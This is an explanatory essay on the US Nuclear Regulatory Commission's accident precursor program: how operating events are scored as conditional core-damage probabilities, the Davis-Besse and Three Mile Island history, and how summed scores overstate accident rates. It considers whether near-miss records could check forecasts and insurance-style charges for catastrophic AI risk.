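# Using accident precursors to check AI risk estimates after the fact

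## Why a forecast of a rare catastrophe needs a check from near misses

Accident precursor analysis estimates how likely a severe accident is from events that went part of the way to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has run such a program since 1979. Its analysts take actual breakdowns at power plants and calculate how close each came to core damage, meaning serious damage to a reactor's fuel from overheating. Over the years, the results provide a second estimate of accident risk that can be compared with the one engineers calculated beforehand.

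Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is similarly hard to measure. The catastrophe has not happened, so anyone who wants to tax or insure the risk has to rely on forecasts. Records of AI incidents and near misses might correct those forecasts, if the conditions that make the method work for reactors also hold for AI.

### Putting a price on a forecast

An ex ante estimate is a probability of catastrophe stated before the period it covers, using a model or expert judgment. A charge is any payment that rises with the estimated risk, such as a levy, permit price or insurance premium. In the simplest case, the charge equals the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage.

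Suppose a plant's chance of an accident is estimated in advance at 1 in 10,000 a year, and an accident would cost $10 billion. If the operator is charged the expected cost, it pays $1 million a year. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the charge should be $10 million, and the operator underpays by $9 million every year without the shortfall appearing in anyone's accounts. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the charge should be $100,000, and the operator pays ten times too much. In all three cases the plant will most likely run for decades without an accident, so its history doesn't show which charge was right.

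### What accident-free years can establish

A clean record gives some information about the risk of an accident, in the form of an upper limit. Suppose the true probability of an accident is p in every year and the years are independent. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

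Reactor engineers had a record of this kind in 1978. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) counted some 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of commercial operation with the largest reactors. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, which the group wrote gave "at best an upper bound" on the probability. The 3/n rule puts that bound at 1 in 100 a year, so a fair charge for the plant in the example could be anything up to $100 million. The US Navy had run its own reactors for about 2,000 more reactor-years, though Lewis and colleagues doubted how far that experience applied. Counting all of it as accident-free lowers the bound only to about 1 in 770 a year.

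Confirming an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 per year takes about 30,000 accident-free system-years. A fleet of 100 reactors would need 300 years to accumulate that record, and the reactors would have to stay unchanged the whole time, because the calculation assumes the same risk every year.

Expert judgment is limited by the same shortage of outcomes. Lewis and colleagues defended its use by pointing to horse races, where the starting odds set by experienced handicappers and the betting public agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. But handicappers learn the result of every race within minutes, while nobody who forecast core melts in commercial reactors had ever seen one.

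### Events partway along an accident path

When a type of accident has rarely or never happened, engineers estimate its probability by breaking it into steps. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the paths to an accident and multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each path. A PRA can use an event tree, which starts from an initiating event (the disturbance that begins an accident path) and splits in two at each barrier (a safeguard that must fail for the path to continue).

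Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years on average. Emergency generators should then start, but 1 time in 100 they don't. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but the pump fails 1 time in 10. The event tree has three endings: the generators work, the generators fail but the pump works, or both fail and the core overheats. The probability of the last is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 a year. These rates are invented to match the earlier example.

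| How far the path goes | Rate per plant per year | Expected number at 100 plants in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Power fails and the generators fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Power, generators and pump all fail (core damage) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

Now suppose the power fails at one plant, the generators do not start, and the pump works. Nobody is hurt, but only the pump prevented an accident, and the conditional probability of core damage, given the earlier failures, was 1 in 10. This is a near miss, an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm if a few things had gone differently. It is also a precursor, a real event or fault that completes part of a path to a severe accident and scores above a set threshold. A fault that someone finds in time can also be a precursor, such as a generator that would not have started if needed.

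The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) calls near misses of this sort "fragments of an accident scenario". They are often more common than the accident itself, so they can be used to check a forecast within a working lifetime. If the forecast implied one double failure across the 100 plants in a decade and five occurred, chance would be a poor explanation, because a correct forecast would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time. A better explanation would be that the forecast's failure rate for the generators was too low. With the other numbers unchanged, correcting that rate would raise the accident estimate about fivefold and the charge from $1 million to about $5 million. However, the pump's 1 in 10 chance of failure would still come from the model, and five demands on the pump in a decade would do little to test it.

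### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first PRA of commercial nuclear plants was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. Its team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, critics attacked the study's incomplete data, flawed calculations and thin peer review, and no regulatory report had met a harsher reception. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, usually called the Lewis committee, which reported in September 1978.

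Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound but the numbers much less certain than WASH-1400 had claimed. WASH-1400 gave its result an uncertainty of a factor of five. The committee thought this was too small but could not say by how much, or whether the accident probability was too high or too low. Committee member Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis agreed.

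A calculation in WASH-1400 shows how uncertain an estimate made in advance can be. The report estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to insert. It used a low case, in which rods fail independently, and a high case, in which one rod failure in a hundred makes the other two fail as well. It then multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a plain average would have given about one in a million. The data favored neither method, so the estimate could differ by a factor of about a thousand depending on which one was used.

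The same chapter contains an early example of using a precursor to check an estimate that the accident record could not test. During a test that harmed nobody, staff at a US-designed reactor in Germany found that its emergency shutdown system was inoperable. NRC staff divided that one failure by 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, which gives a rate of about 1.5 failures per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is inoperable when a plant needs it is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. The evidence is weak, because even if the WASH-1400 estimate were correct, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing at least one such failure in that much experience.

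According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee recommended applying the kind of analysis used in WASH-1400, with peer review, to potentially significant accident sequences and precursors as they occurred.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Six months later, on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, opened as designed but then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the water level in the pressurizer was high, and the operators,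 trained to avoid overfilling it, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission found that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Much of this had happened before, on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor sheet, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, traces the event to a false signal that shut off the feedwater to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, the editor wrote that the event started "almost exactly like" the one at Three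 Mile Island. The operators also made the same mistake of interfering with the emergency cooling when they saw the pressurizer level rise.

Davis-Besse differed from Three Mile Island in how much heat the core was producing and how long the leak lasted. Davis-Besse was running at 9% power, and its operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about 20 minutes according to the President's Commission, or about 25 according to the NRC. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. Both his company and the NRC had investigated the event, but neither told other plants what operators should do. The President's Commission concluded in *The Need For Change* (1979) that such inaction came partly from the clean record itself, because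 years without harm to any member of the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction.

The scores that analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later calculated don't show that a precursor program would have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. The Davis-Besse valve event scored 1 in 1,000, just high enough for the agency's list of significant precursors. Eight events between that day and the accident scored higher, including one at Three Mile Island's second reactor in April 1978. The highest, at the Rancho Seco plant in March 1978, scored 3 in 10. Anyone ranking events by score would have had several more urgent ones to deal with. The stronger reason to analyze the valve event was that it revealed a sequence of events, including the operators' mistake, that could recur at other plants of the same make.

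WASH-1400 had covered this type of accident. According to the President's Commission, its figures implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. The accident couldn't establish the true rate either, because one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 16,000 reactor-years to about 1 in 70. In the summer of 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program on the Lewis committee's advice (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

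### Five premises for AI

A similar check on AI forecasts, and on any charge that rests on them, would work only if five premises hold.

1. There is a model to score events against. The 1 in 10 in the example came from a tree that somebody had drawn and filled with numbers before the event. The NRC had WASH-1400 four years before it had a precursor program.

2. Someone records the events together with the exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. Five failures in a thousand reactor-years and five in a hundred thousand imply very different rates. Federal law requires reactor operators to report safety failures, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute.

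3. The events lie on a path to catastrophe, and analysts can score them consistently. An incident, in the sense of an event that someone recorded because it caused harm or broke a rule, may lie on no such path at all.

4. Enough evidence arrives before the systems change. A single modification can undo a long record: Lewis and colleagues mention an automatic pump trip, missing from many reactors in 1975, that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten.

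5. Tying money to the record does not spoil the record. An operator whose charge rises with every reported event has a reason to report fewer of them. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners directed that the assessment of operating events stay independent of licensing, whereas a charge based on precursors would link the assessment to the operator's costs on purpose.

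## How the US nuclear regulator scores an operating event

The NRC has a written procedure for turning an operator's event report into a score, which is a probability of core damage. The agency uses the score to compare events as different as a transformer fire at one plant and a broken valve at another, and to decide which events count as precursors. Most of the procedure is arithmetic, but analysts also make several choices, some of which can change whether an event counts as a precursor.

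### From the event report to the final score

An operator has to send the NRC a licensee event report after certain kinds of equipment failure, unplanned shutdown or breach of its license conditions. Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the agency, checks each report against a list of criteria. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a report stays in the process if it describes at least one of the following:

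- a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) with complications, such as two or more control rods that did not insert
- a trip that came with a fault able to start an accident path, such as a loss of outside power or a leak of cooling water
- a loss of function in safety equipment, such as an emergency generator
- an event that the operator itself scored at 1 in a million or higher
- any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage

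About 85% of reports meet none of these criteria and drop out. The last criterion relies on judgment, but it keeps unfamiliar kinds of events from dropping out because no specific rule covers them.

An NRC analyst reviews the reports that remain. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions about how long a fault lasted and how much it disabled is often enough. If the result falls below the threshold, the event is not a precursor. The analyst can also rule out an event without a calculation if the equipment could still have done its job, or if it was out of action for less time than the plant's license allows. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an example at the Dresden plant, where staff found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A technical evaluation showed that the system would have worked despite the air, so the event was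 not counted as a precursor.

The other events get a detailed analysis using the NRC's computer model of the plant, a PRA with event trees like the one in the earlier example but far larger. The analyst first establishes what happened and changes the model wherever it does not represent the event properly. The analyst then calculates an initial score, assuming that the crew repairs nothing. Considering what the crew could realistically have restored in time can lower this score. Finally, the analyst checks the accident paths that contribute most to the result, and errors found there often lead to further changes in the model.

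These changes can affect the score as much as the facts of the event do. In October 2024, a relief valve on the pressurizer at the South Texas Project's first reactor failed to open during a test. The NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) lists several changes that analysts made to the plant's model before scoring the fault. One was to require only one of the two relief valves to open for feed and bleed, an emergency method in which operators pump water into the reactor and release it through those valves. The analysts based this change on calculations of heat and flow. If the model had required both valves, the failure of one would have ruled the method out, and the score would have been higher.

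A second analyst and the head of the branch check every evaluation, including the rough ones. Division managers also review every analysis that exceeds the threshold. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on a preliminary precursor analysis. Before 2024, the NRC asked operators to review an analysis only if the score was 1 in 10,000 or higher.

Operators do not have to reply, but an operator that wants a lower score needs documents to support its case. Suppose the analyst treated a failed pump as a serious loss, but the plant also had a standby pump. To get credit for the standby pump, the operator must show, among other things, that procedures for using it existed at the time, that the crew had trained on it, and that there would have been enough time to start it. Equipment added after the event does not count. The requirement for documents matters because the operator benefits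 from a low score and usually knows the plant better than the analyst does.

### Scoring an initiating event

The NRC uses one score for initiating events and another for faults found before an initiating event occurs. The first score is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

To calculate the score, the analyst sets the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened. The analyst also treats equipment that failed, or was out for maintenance at the time, as certain to fail unless the crew could have restored it. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing. None of these events ended in core damage, so if the analyst treated every success as certain, every score would be zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore defines the score in terms of "postulated" further failures.

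If the invented plant from the earlier example loses outside power and the generators start, the score is 1 × 1/100 (for the generators) × 1/10 (for the steam-driven pump), or 1 in 1,000. If the generators do not start, the score is the 1 in 10 calculated earlier. The crew keeps the core cool in both cases, but the second event scores 100 times higher because one barrier is left instead of two.

Real plants have more barriers than this. When South Texas's first reactor lost outside power on July 24, 2024, its emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started, and the event scored 4 in a million.

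### Scoring a fault that lasted for some time

Many faults come to light during a test or inspection, when nothing else has gone wrong. The NRC calls such a fault a degraded condition. Its score is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time that the equipment was out of service:

ΔCDP = (F₁ − F₀) × T

Here F₀ is the plant's normal core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. F₁ is that frequency with the fault present, and T is how long the fault lasted, in years.

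Suppose a failed generator raises the core damage frequency from 1 in 100,000 a year to 3 in 100,000, and the fault lasts 90 days. An increase of 2 in 100,000 a year over about a quarter of a year gives an increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) of about 5 in a million. If the fault had lasted only 18 days, the ΔCDP would have been just under 1 in a million. A modest fault that nobody notices for months can therefore score higher than a serious one that the crew fixes within hours.

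The same arithmetic applies to the NRC's South Texas analysis. In late 2023, a leak disabled one part of the plant's chilled-water system for about 14 days. In the owner's risk model, the frequency of core damage from fires was 0.63 in a million per year, and losing a chiller multiplied it by 12.3. The increase is 11.3 × 0.63, or about 7.1 in a million per year. Over 14 days, this adds 0.27 in a million to the probability of core damage, which matches the NRC's figure for the fire risk.

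The NRC's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), limits the duration counted for a fault to one year. Analysts start from one year and adjust it to fit the event. The relief valve at South Texas had a loose electrical connection from November 2021 until November 2024, but the analysts counted only one of those three years. Leaving out fires and other faults, they scored the loose connection at 0.56 in a million. Three years at the same rate would have been about 1.7 in a million.

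Sometimes a reactor trips while some of its equipment is also faulty. Analysts then calculate both scores and record the higher one.

### Thresholds and colors

A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. The NRC has two further labels for the most serious precursors, and its inspectors grade an operator's failings on a related color scale. The NRC's public web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes both scales.

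| Score | Precursor label | Color for an inspection finding | Event with a score in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | None | Green | Calvert Cliffs 1, generator fault, 2024: 1 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White | South Texas 1, loss of outside power, 2024: 4 in a million |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow | Sequoyah 1, generator failure, 2023: 1 in 100,000 |
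| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red | Duane Arnold, loss of outside power, 2020: 8 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ or higher | Significant precursor | Red | Davis-Besse, damaged reactor vessel head and other faults, 2002: 6 in 1,000 |

The events in the table illustrate the scores, and not all of them received a color. The Duane Arnold figure comes from the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), an analysis of a severe windstorm in August 2020. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and as of July 2024 the latest on its list was the 2002 Davis-Besse event. The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident because that accident actually damaged the core.

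A color is a judgment about the operator, and it affects how closely the NRC supervises the plant. The precursor program often adopts the color as its official result to avoid repeating work. This loses some information, because a White finding can stand for any score between 1 and 10 in a million, which is a wide range for checking a forecast.

Initiating events have a different threshold. Every reactor trip carries some risk of core damage, even when all the safety equipment works, and the NRC did not want routine trips to fill its list. The analyst therefore looks up the plant's scores for two events, a loss of main feedwater and a loss of the condenser that normally carries away its heat, assuming the crew cannot restore what was lost. If the higher score is above 1 in a million, it becomes the threshold for initiating events at that plant. According to the NRC, this rule has kept uncomplicated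 trips off the list since 1988.

### The transformer fire at Waterford

On March 21, 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged another transformer, which cut outside power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment. An emergency generator started and supplied that equipment. Meanwhile, the feedwater control valves stopped responding automatically, and too much water flowed into the steam generators. The reactor cooled, and its pressure dropped far enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection, but the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

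The NRC scored the Waterford fire at 6 in a million. That is six times the threshold for a degraded condition, but the fire was an initiating event, and Waterford's own threshold for those is 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. The loss of power at South Texas four months later scored only 4 in a million but did count as one.

A plant-specific threshold suits an agency that wants to know which events were unusually bad for the plant where they happened. It is less useful for estimating how often accidents should occur, because a score of 6 in a million represents the same risk at every plant. Anyone who works only from the precursor list will miss the Waterford fire and any similar event at a plant with a high threshold.

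Waterford did have a precursor later that year. In October, an emergency generator failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC traced the fault back over 94 days. There was no fire and no reactor trip, but the preliminary inspection finding was worse than Green.

### Overlapping faults

Two faults can be far more dangerous together than separately, especially if one piece of equipment backs up the other. The NRC calls such combinations windowed events, and analysts look for them in the plant's other reports.

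At South Texas, for example, the analysts counted the relief valve as out of service for a year. For 36 hours of that year, the plant's other relief valve was also out of service for tests and maintenance. Those hours made up 0.4% of the year but about 13% of the valve's score, so each hour with both valves out was nearly 40 times as risky as an hour with only one out.

The search also turned up six other events at the reactor during the same year. Two of them, both faults in the chilled-water system, scored about 0.4 and 0.5 in a million even after the analysts recalculated them with the broken valve included, so neither was a precursor in its own right. The final score for the valve combined several parts:

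| Part of the score | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|
| Relief valve, including the 36 hours with both valves out | 0.56 in a million |
| Estimated extra risk from fires, which the NRC's model of the plant leaves out | 0.49 in a million |
| Six overlapping events | About 1.4 in a million |
| Total | About 2.5 in a million, which the NRC rounded to 3 |

The valve and fire estimates together came to about 1.1 in a million, barely above the threshold for a precursor. Including the overlapping events put the case clearly above it.

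Analysts discover some overlaps only after the event. In one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's examples, a reactor trips and all the equipment it needs works, but a backup pump that wasn't needed fails a test 20 days later. If the pump would also have failed on the day of the trip, the analyst takes that into account when scoring the trip.

Analysts can also miss overlapping faults. They search back one year at most, and they do not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals another fault, although they check for the overlap when they analyze that report. The larger gap is that operators usually do not have to report the failure of a single unit in a system that has several, and these failures are the most likely to combine with another fault. Analysts learn of some of them from inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional analysts.

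### Equipment out for planned maintenance

Every plant takes safety equipment out of service from time to time, and the NRC's models already account for this. In one of the agency's examples, a generator has a 1.48% chance of being out for maintenance or testing at any given moment. If analysts added each maintenance period to the score, they would count some of the risk twice.

They avoid this by comparing the actual maintenance time with the average. Suppose one generator has a hidden fault for three months, and its twin is out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time. Average maintenance over three months is about 32 hours, so the model already includes enough risk from maintenance and the analyst adds nothing. If instead the fault lasts 15 days and the twin is out for 7 of them, the average is about 5 hours, far less than the actual 168. (The NRC's calculation gives 2.5 hours because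 it uses 7 days where it should use 15, but the conclusion is the same.) The analyst then separately scores the 8 days with one generator out and the 7 days with both out, and adds the results.

Initiating events don't require such a comparison. If outside power fails while a generator is disassembled, the analyst always models the generator as certain to be unavailable.

An alarming combination of failures can still fall short of being a precursor if it is brief. At Watts Bar's second reactor in May 2024, one half of a cooling system that also serves in emergencies was out for planned maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve in the other half. The system lost its safety function until the operator reopened the valve 4 minutes later. To add a 1 in a million chance of core damage in that time, the mistake would have had to raise the core damage frequency by about 1 in 8 per year.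 The NRC graded the mistake Green, and it was not a precursor.

### Precursors, near misses, incidents and findings

The National Academy of Engineering's 2004 project defined precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The NRC also requires an event's score to meet a fixed cutoff. The Waterford fire fits the Academy's definition, because a loss of power and a string of equipment faults are typical early steps toward core damage, but its score is below the NRC's cutoff. The NRC's definition is more useful for checking a forecast, because different people can use the score and cutoff to count the same events.

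The Watts Bar mistake was an incident because the operator broke the plant's procedures, whatever the effect on risk. It also sounds like a near miss, since for 4 minutes the plant lacked a system that it might have needed, though serious harm would have followed only if an emergency had begun within those minutes. Calling it a near miss means only that an accident was possible, while the score estimates how likely the accident was.

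Many precursors are hidden faults that look nothing like a near miss while they last, so a record of only dramatic events will leave most of them out.

Unlike a precursor, an inspection finding requires a failing by the operator. When an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC first treated it as a likely finding. It later concluded that no failing by the operator had caused the breakdown, so there was no finding. The precursor program still scored the failure, at 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and 1 in 200,000 for the other, and counted it as two precursors. In 2024, inspectors issued a White finding about security at the Millstone plant, but it had no bearing on the risk of core damage, so the precursor program did not count it.

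This separation is useful for testing a forecast because equipment sometimes breaks even when everyone has done their job, and those failures are part of the accident rate that the forecast is supposed to predict.

### The counts for 2024 and 2025

American plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC. The first screening removed 141 of them and left 24 for analysis. Eight of the 24 produced nine precursors, because one report covered a generator fault that affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. The tenth precursor was the generator failure at Waterford, for which the NRC had an inspection finding but no event report. The legal duty to report events therefore did not capture every precursor.

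Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were degraded conditions, and the other two were initiating events at South Texas. Five of the degraded conditions involved emergency generators, and a sixth involved the ventilation of a generator room. No precursor had a final score high enough to count as important, although the Waterford result was still preliminary when the NRC published its report. The official result for eight of the ten was an inspection finding, so only two had a score of their own.

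From 2015 to 2024, the NRC counted 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them were important precursors, both losses of outside power. The 2024 count was slightly above the average of 7.4 a year. If precursors occurred independently at that average rate, about one year in five would have ten or more by chance alone. In practice they tend to cluster, so the yearly count varies even more. South Texas had three precursors in 2024 after only one in all the years before, and the shared fault at Susquehanna counted twice.

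The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, released on June 16, 2026, adds another year to the record. There are so few precursors each year that the 2025 count would have to be very different from the average to be much evidence that risk had changed.

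## From scored events to an accident rate

Each score describes one event at one plant, so analysts have to combine many scores into a rate before they can check a forecast of how often accidents happen, or a charge based on that forecast. The simplest method is to add the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years over which the events occurred. The NRC's contractors did this in 1982 and got a rate dozens of times higher than the one in WASH-1400. The nuclear industry rejected the figure. Some of its objections were weak, but simply adding the scores does overstate the risk on average.

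### Adding up the scores

Suppose ten plants run for ten years, which makes 100 reactor-years, and have three precursors that score 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The scores add up to 0.111. Dividing by 100 reactor-years gives 0.00111, or about 11 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. In symbols,

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n events and T is the number of reactor-years.

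*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains the sum by comparing it with a PRA. The sum uses the PRA's estimate of how likely core damage is once a starting condition has occurred, but takes the occurrences from the record, counting a condition as one if it occurred and zero if it did not. For example, nobody has to estimate how often outside power fails, because the record contains the failures.

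One event scored at 1 in 10 adds as much to the total as 100,000 events scored at 1 in a million, so the rate depends mostly on the few worst events and on how well the analysts scored them.

### The 1982 report

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to American plants from 1969 to 1979. Working as contractors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they screened about 19,400 event reports, studied 529 closely and selected 169 as precursors. Fifty-two of these scored 1 in 1,000 or higher. Minarick and Kukielka estimated 17 to 45 cases of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison later gave a single figure of 23 per 10,000 for the same period.

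WASH-1400 had estimated about 0.5 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 20,000. Its uncertainty factor of five gives a range of 0.1 to 2.5, and even the low end of the 1982 estimate is about seven times the top of that range. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting. But about half of the core at Three Mile Island melted, so that accident counts under either definition.

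Most of the inputs differed much less than the final rates. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their initiating-event rates and failure probabilities were within a factor of 10 of those in WASH-1400. But on a path with three steps, three tenfold errors in the same direction multiply to a factor of 1,000.

Three events made up most of the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s list of significant precursors has 41 events from those years, with scores that add up to 1.0. The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident, which the NRC gave a score of 1, according to Wheatley and colleagues.

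| Event | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 50% |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.3 | 15% |
| The 39 other events on the list | 0.3 | 15% |
| Total | 2.0 | 100% |

The 117 precursors that scored below 1 in 1,000 could have added at most 0.12 to the total. If a total of 2.0 corresponds to the top of the 1982 range, the plants had run for about 445 reactor-years. That fits the President's Commission's count of about 400 up to the accident in March 1979.

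The Browns Ferry fire started on March 22, 1975, when a worker at the Alabama plant used a candle to look for air leaks around cables. The first reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They kept the core cool with relief valves and with pumps that belonged to other systems. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes workers fetching reels of cable from the warehouse to rig up temporary power during the fire, which lasted more than six hours. No rule required the plant to keep those reels in stock, and a single mistake could have used up the little time available. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 39%, which is largely a judgment about how often such improvisation would succeed.

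On March 20, 1978, the power supply to some of the instruments failed at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California. The main feedwater stopped and the reactor tripped. The faulty instruments showed enough water in the steam generator, so the operators did not promptly open the valves for emergency feedwater. The steam generator boiled dry.

The estimate is much less precise than one would expect from 169 precursors, because three events make up so much of the total. If precursors occur independently at a steady rate, the standard error of the sum is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Here it is √(1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + …), or about 1.1, compared with a total of 2.0. A count of three accidents would have about the same relative error. The true error is larger because the scores are also uncertain.

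The report's sponsors were cautious about the figure. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center where the analysts worked, wrote in a preface that it could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100. Robert Bernero of the NRC wrote in the foreword that the full meaning of the core damage calculations was "not clear".

### The industry's rebuttal and the NRC's reply

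The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a safety organization that American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, had a team check the study. In September 1982 the team concluded that the rate was 30 times too high. Dividing the rate by 30 gives roughly 0.6 to 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, which is close to the estimate in WASH-1400.

Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136, Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, summarized the team's case. Minogue directed research at the NRC, so this is an opponent's summary. Some of the objections concerned the scores. The team said that the event trees did not accurately reflect the equipment plants had, that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were irrelevant. These were reasonable complaints about a study that used the same few event trees for most plants,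 and the Browns Ferry score shows how much could depend on them.

Two other choices in the team's calculation are harder to defend. The team counted reactor-years into 1982 but left out the precursors of the last few years, which lowers the rate. The NRC's list has six significant precursors from 1980 and 1981 alone. The team also gave plants credit for safety improvements that followed Three Mile Island and other accidents. That may be fair for an estimate of the risk in 1982, but Minarick and Kukielka's estimate was for the 1970s, before plants had those improvements.

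The NRC conceded part of the argument. After the reviews, its contractors lowered their estimate by about a quarter, to between 13 and 35 per 10,000 reactor-years. Minogue compared this with the average estimate from the PRAs published by then, about 3 per 10,000. He called the two "not inconsistent" after leaving out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that plants had fixed the problems behind them. With the scores in the table, the remaining events give a rate of about 7 per 10,000, roughly twice the PRA average.

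Leaving out the three worst events is questionable, as is the industry's credit for improvements, because fixing one accident path does nothing to prevent the next unfamiliar one. In the 1970s, events this severe occurred about once every 150 reactor-years.

Minogue also ranked the uses of the precursor program by reliability, with picking out the most important events first and estimating the accident rate last. He argued that results further along an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation, and core damage is at the end of the tree. The failure probability for emergency feedwater, for example, rested on just eight events.

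### Why the sum counts one path several times

Even if every score is correct, simply adding up the scores overestimates the accident rate on average. Suppose a plant has one initiating event a year and two barriers that each fail independently 1 time in 100. The true accident rate is 1 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The table shows what each possible outcome adds to the sum of scores in an average year.

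| Outcome | Frequency per year | Score | Average addition per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first barrier works | 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 in 10,000 |
| The first barrier fails and the second works | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 in 10,000 |
| Both barriers fail and the core is damaged | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 | | About 3 in 10,000 |

Each row by itself is a reasonable estimate of the accident rate. The plain sum adds the three estimates, but an analyst should average them or choose one. With three barriers there would be four rows, and the sum would be about four times too high.

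Faults found during tests make the problem worse. Suppose the barriers fail only because of hidden faults, which put each one out of service 1% of the time. While the first barrier is out, the accident rate is 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. If analysts find and score all of the first barrier's faults, they add about 1% × 1/100, or another 1 in 10,000, to the sum in an average year. Scoring the second barrier's faults adds the same amount, which brings the sum to about five times the true rate.

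A threshold removes some of the excess. The NRC's current rule for initiating events excludes trips in which all the safety equipment works (the first row of the table). The other rows and the hidden faults would still count.

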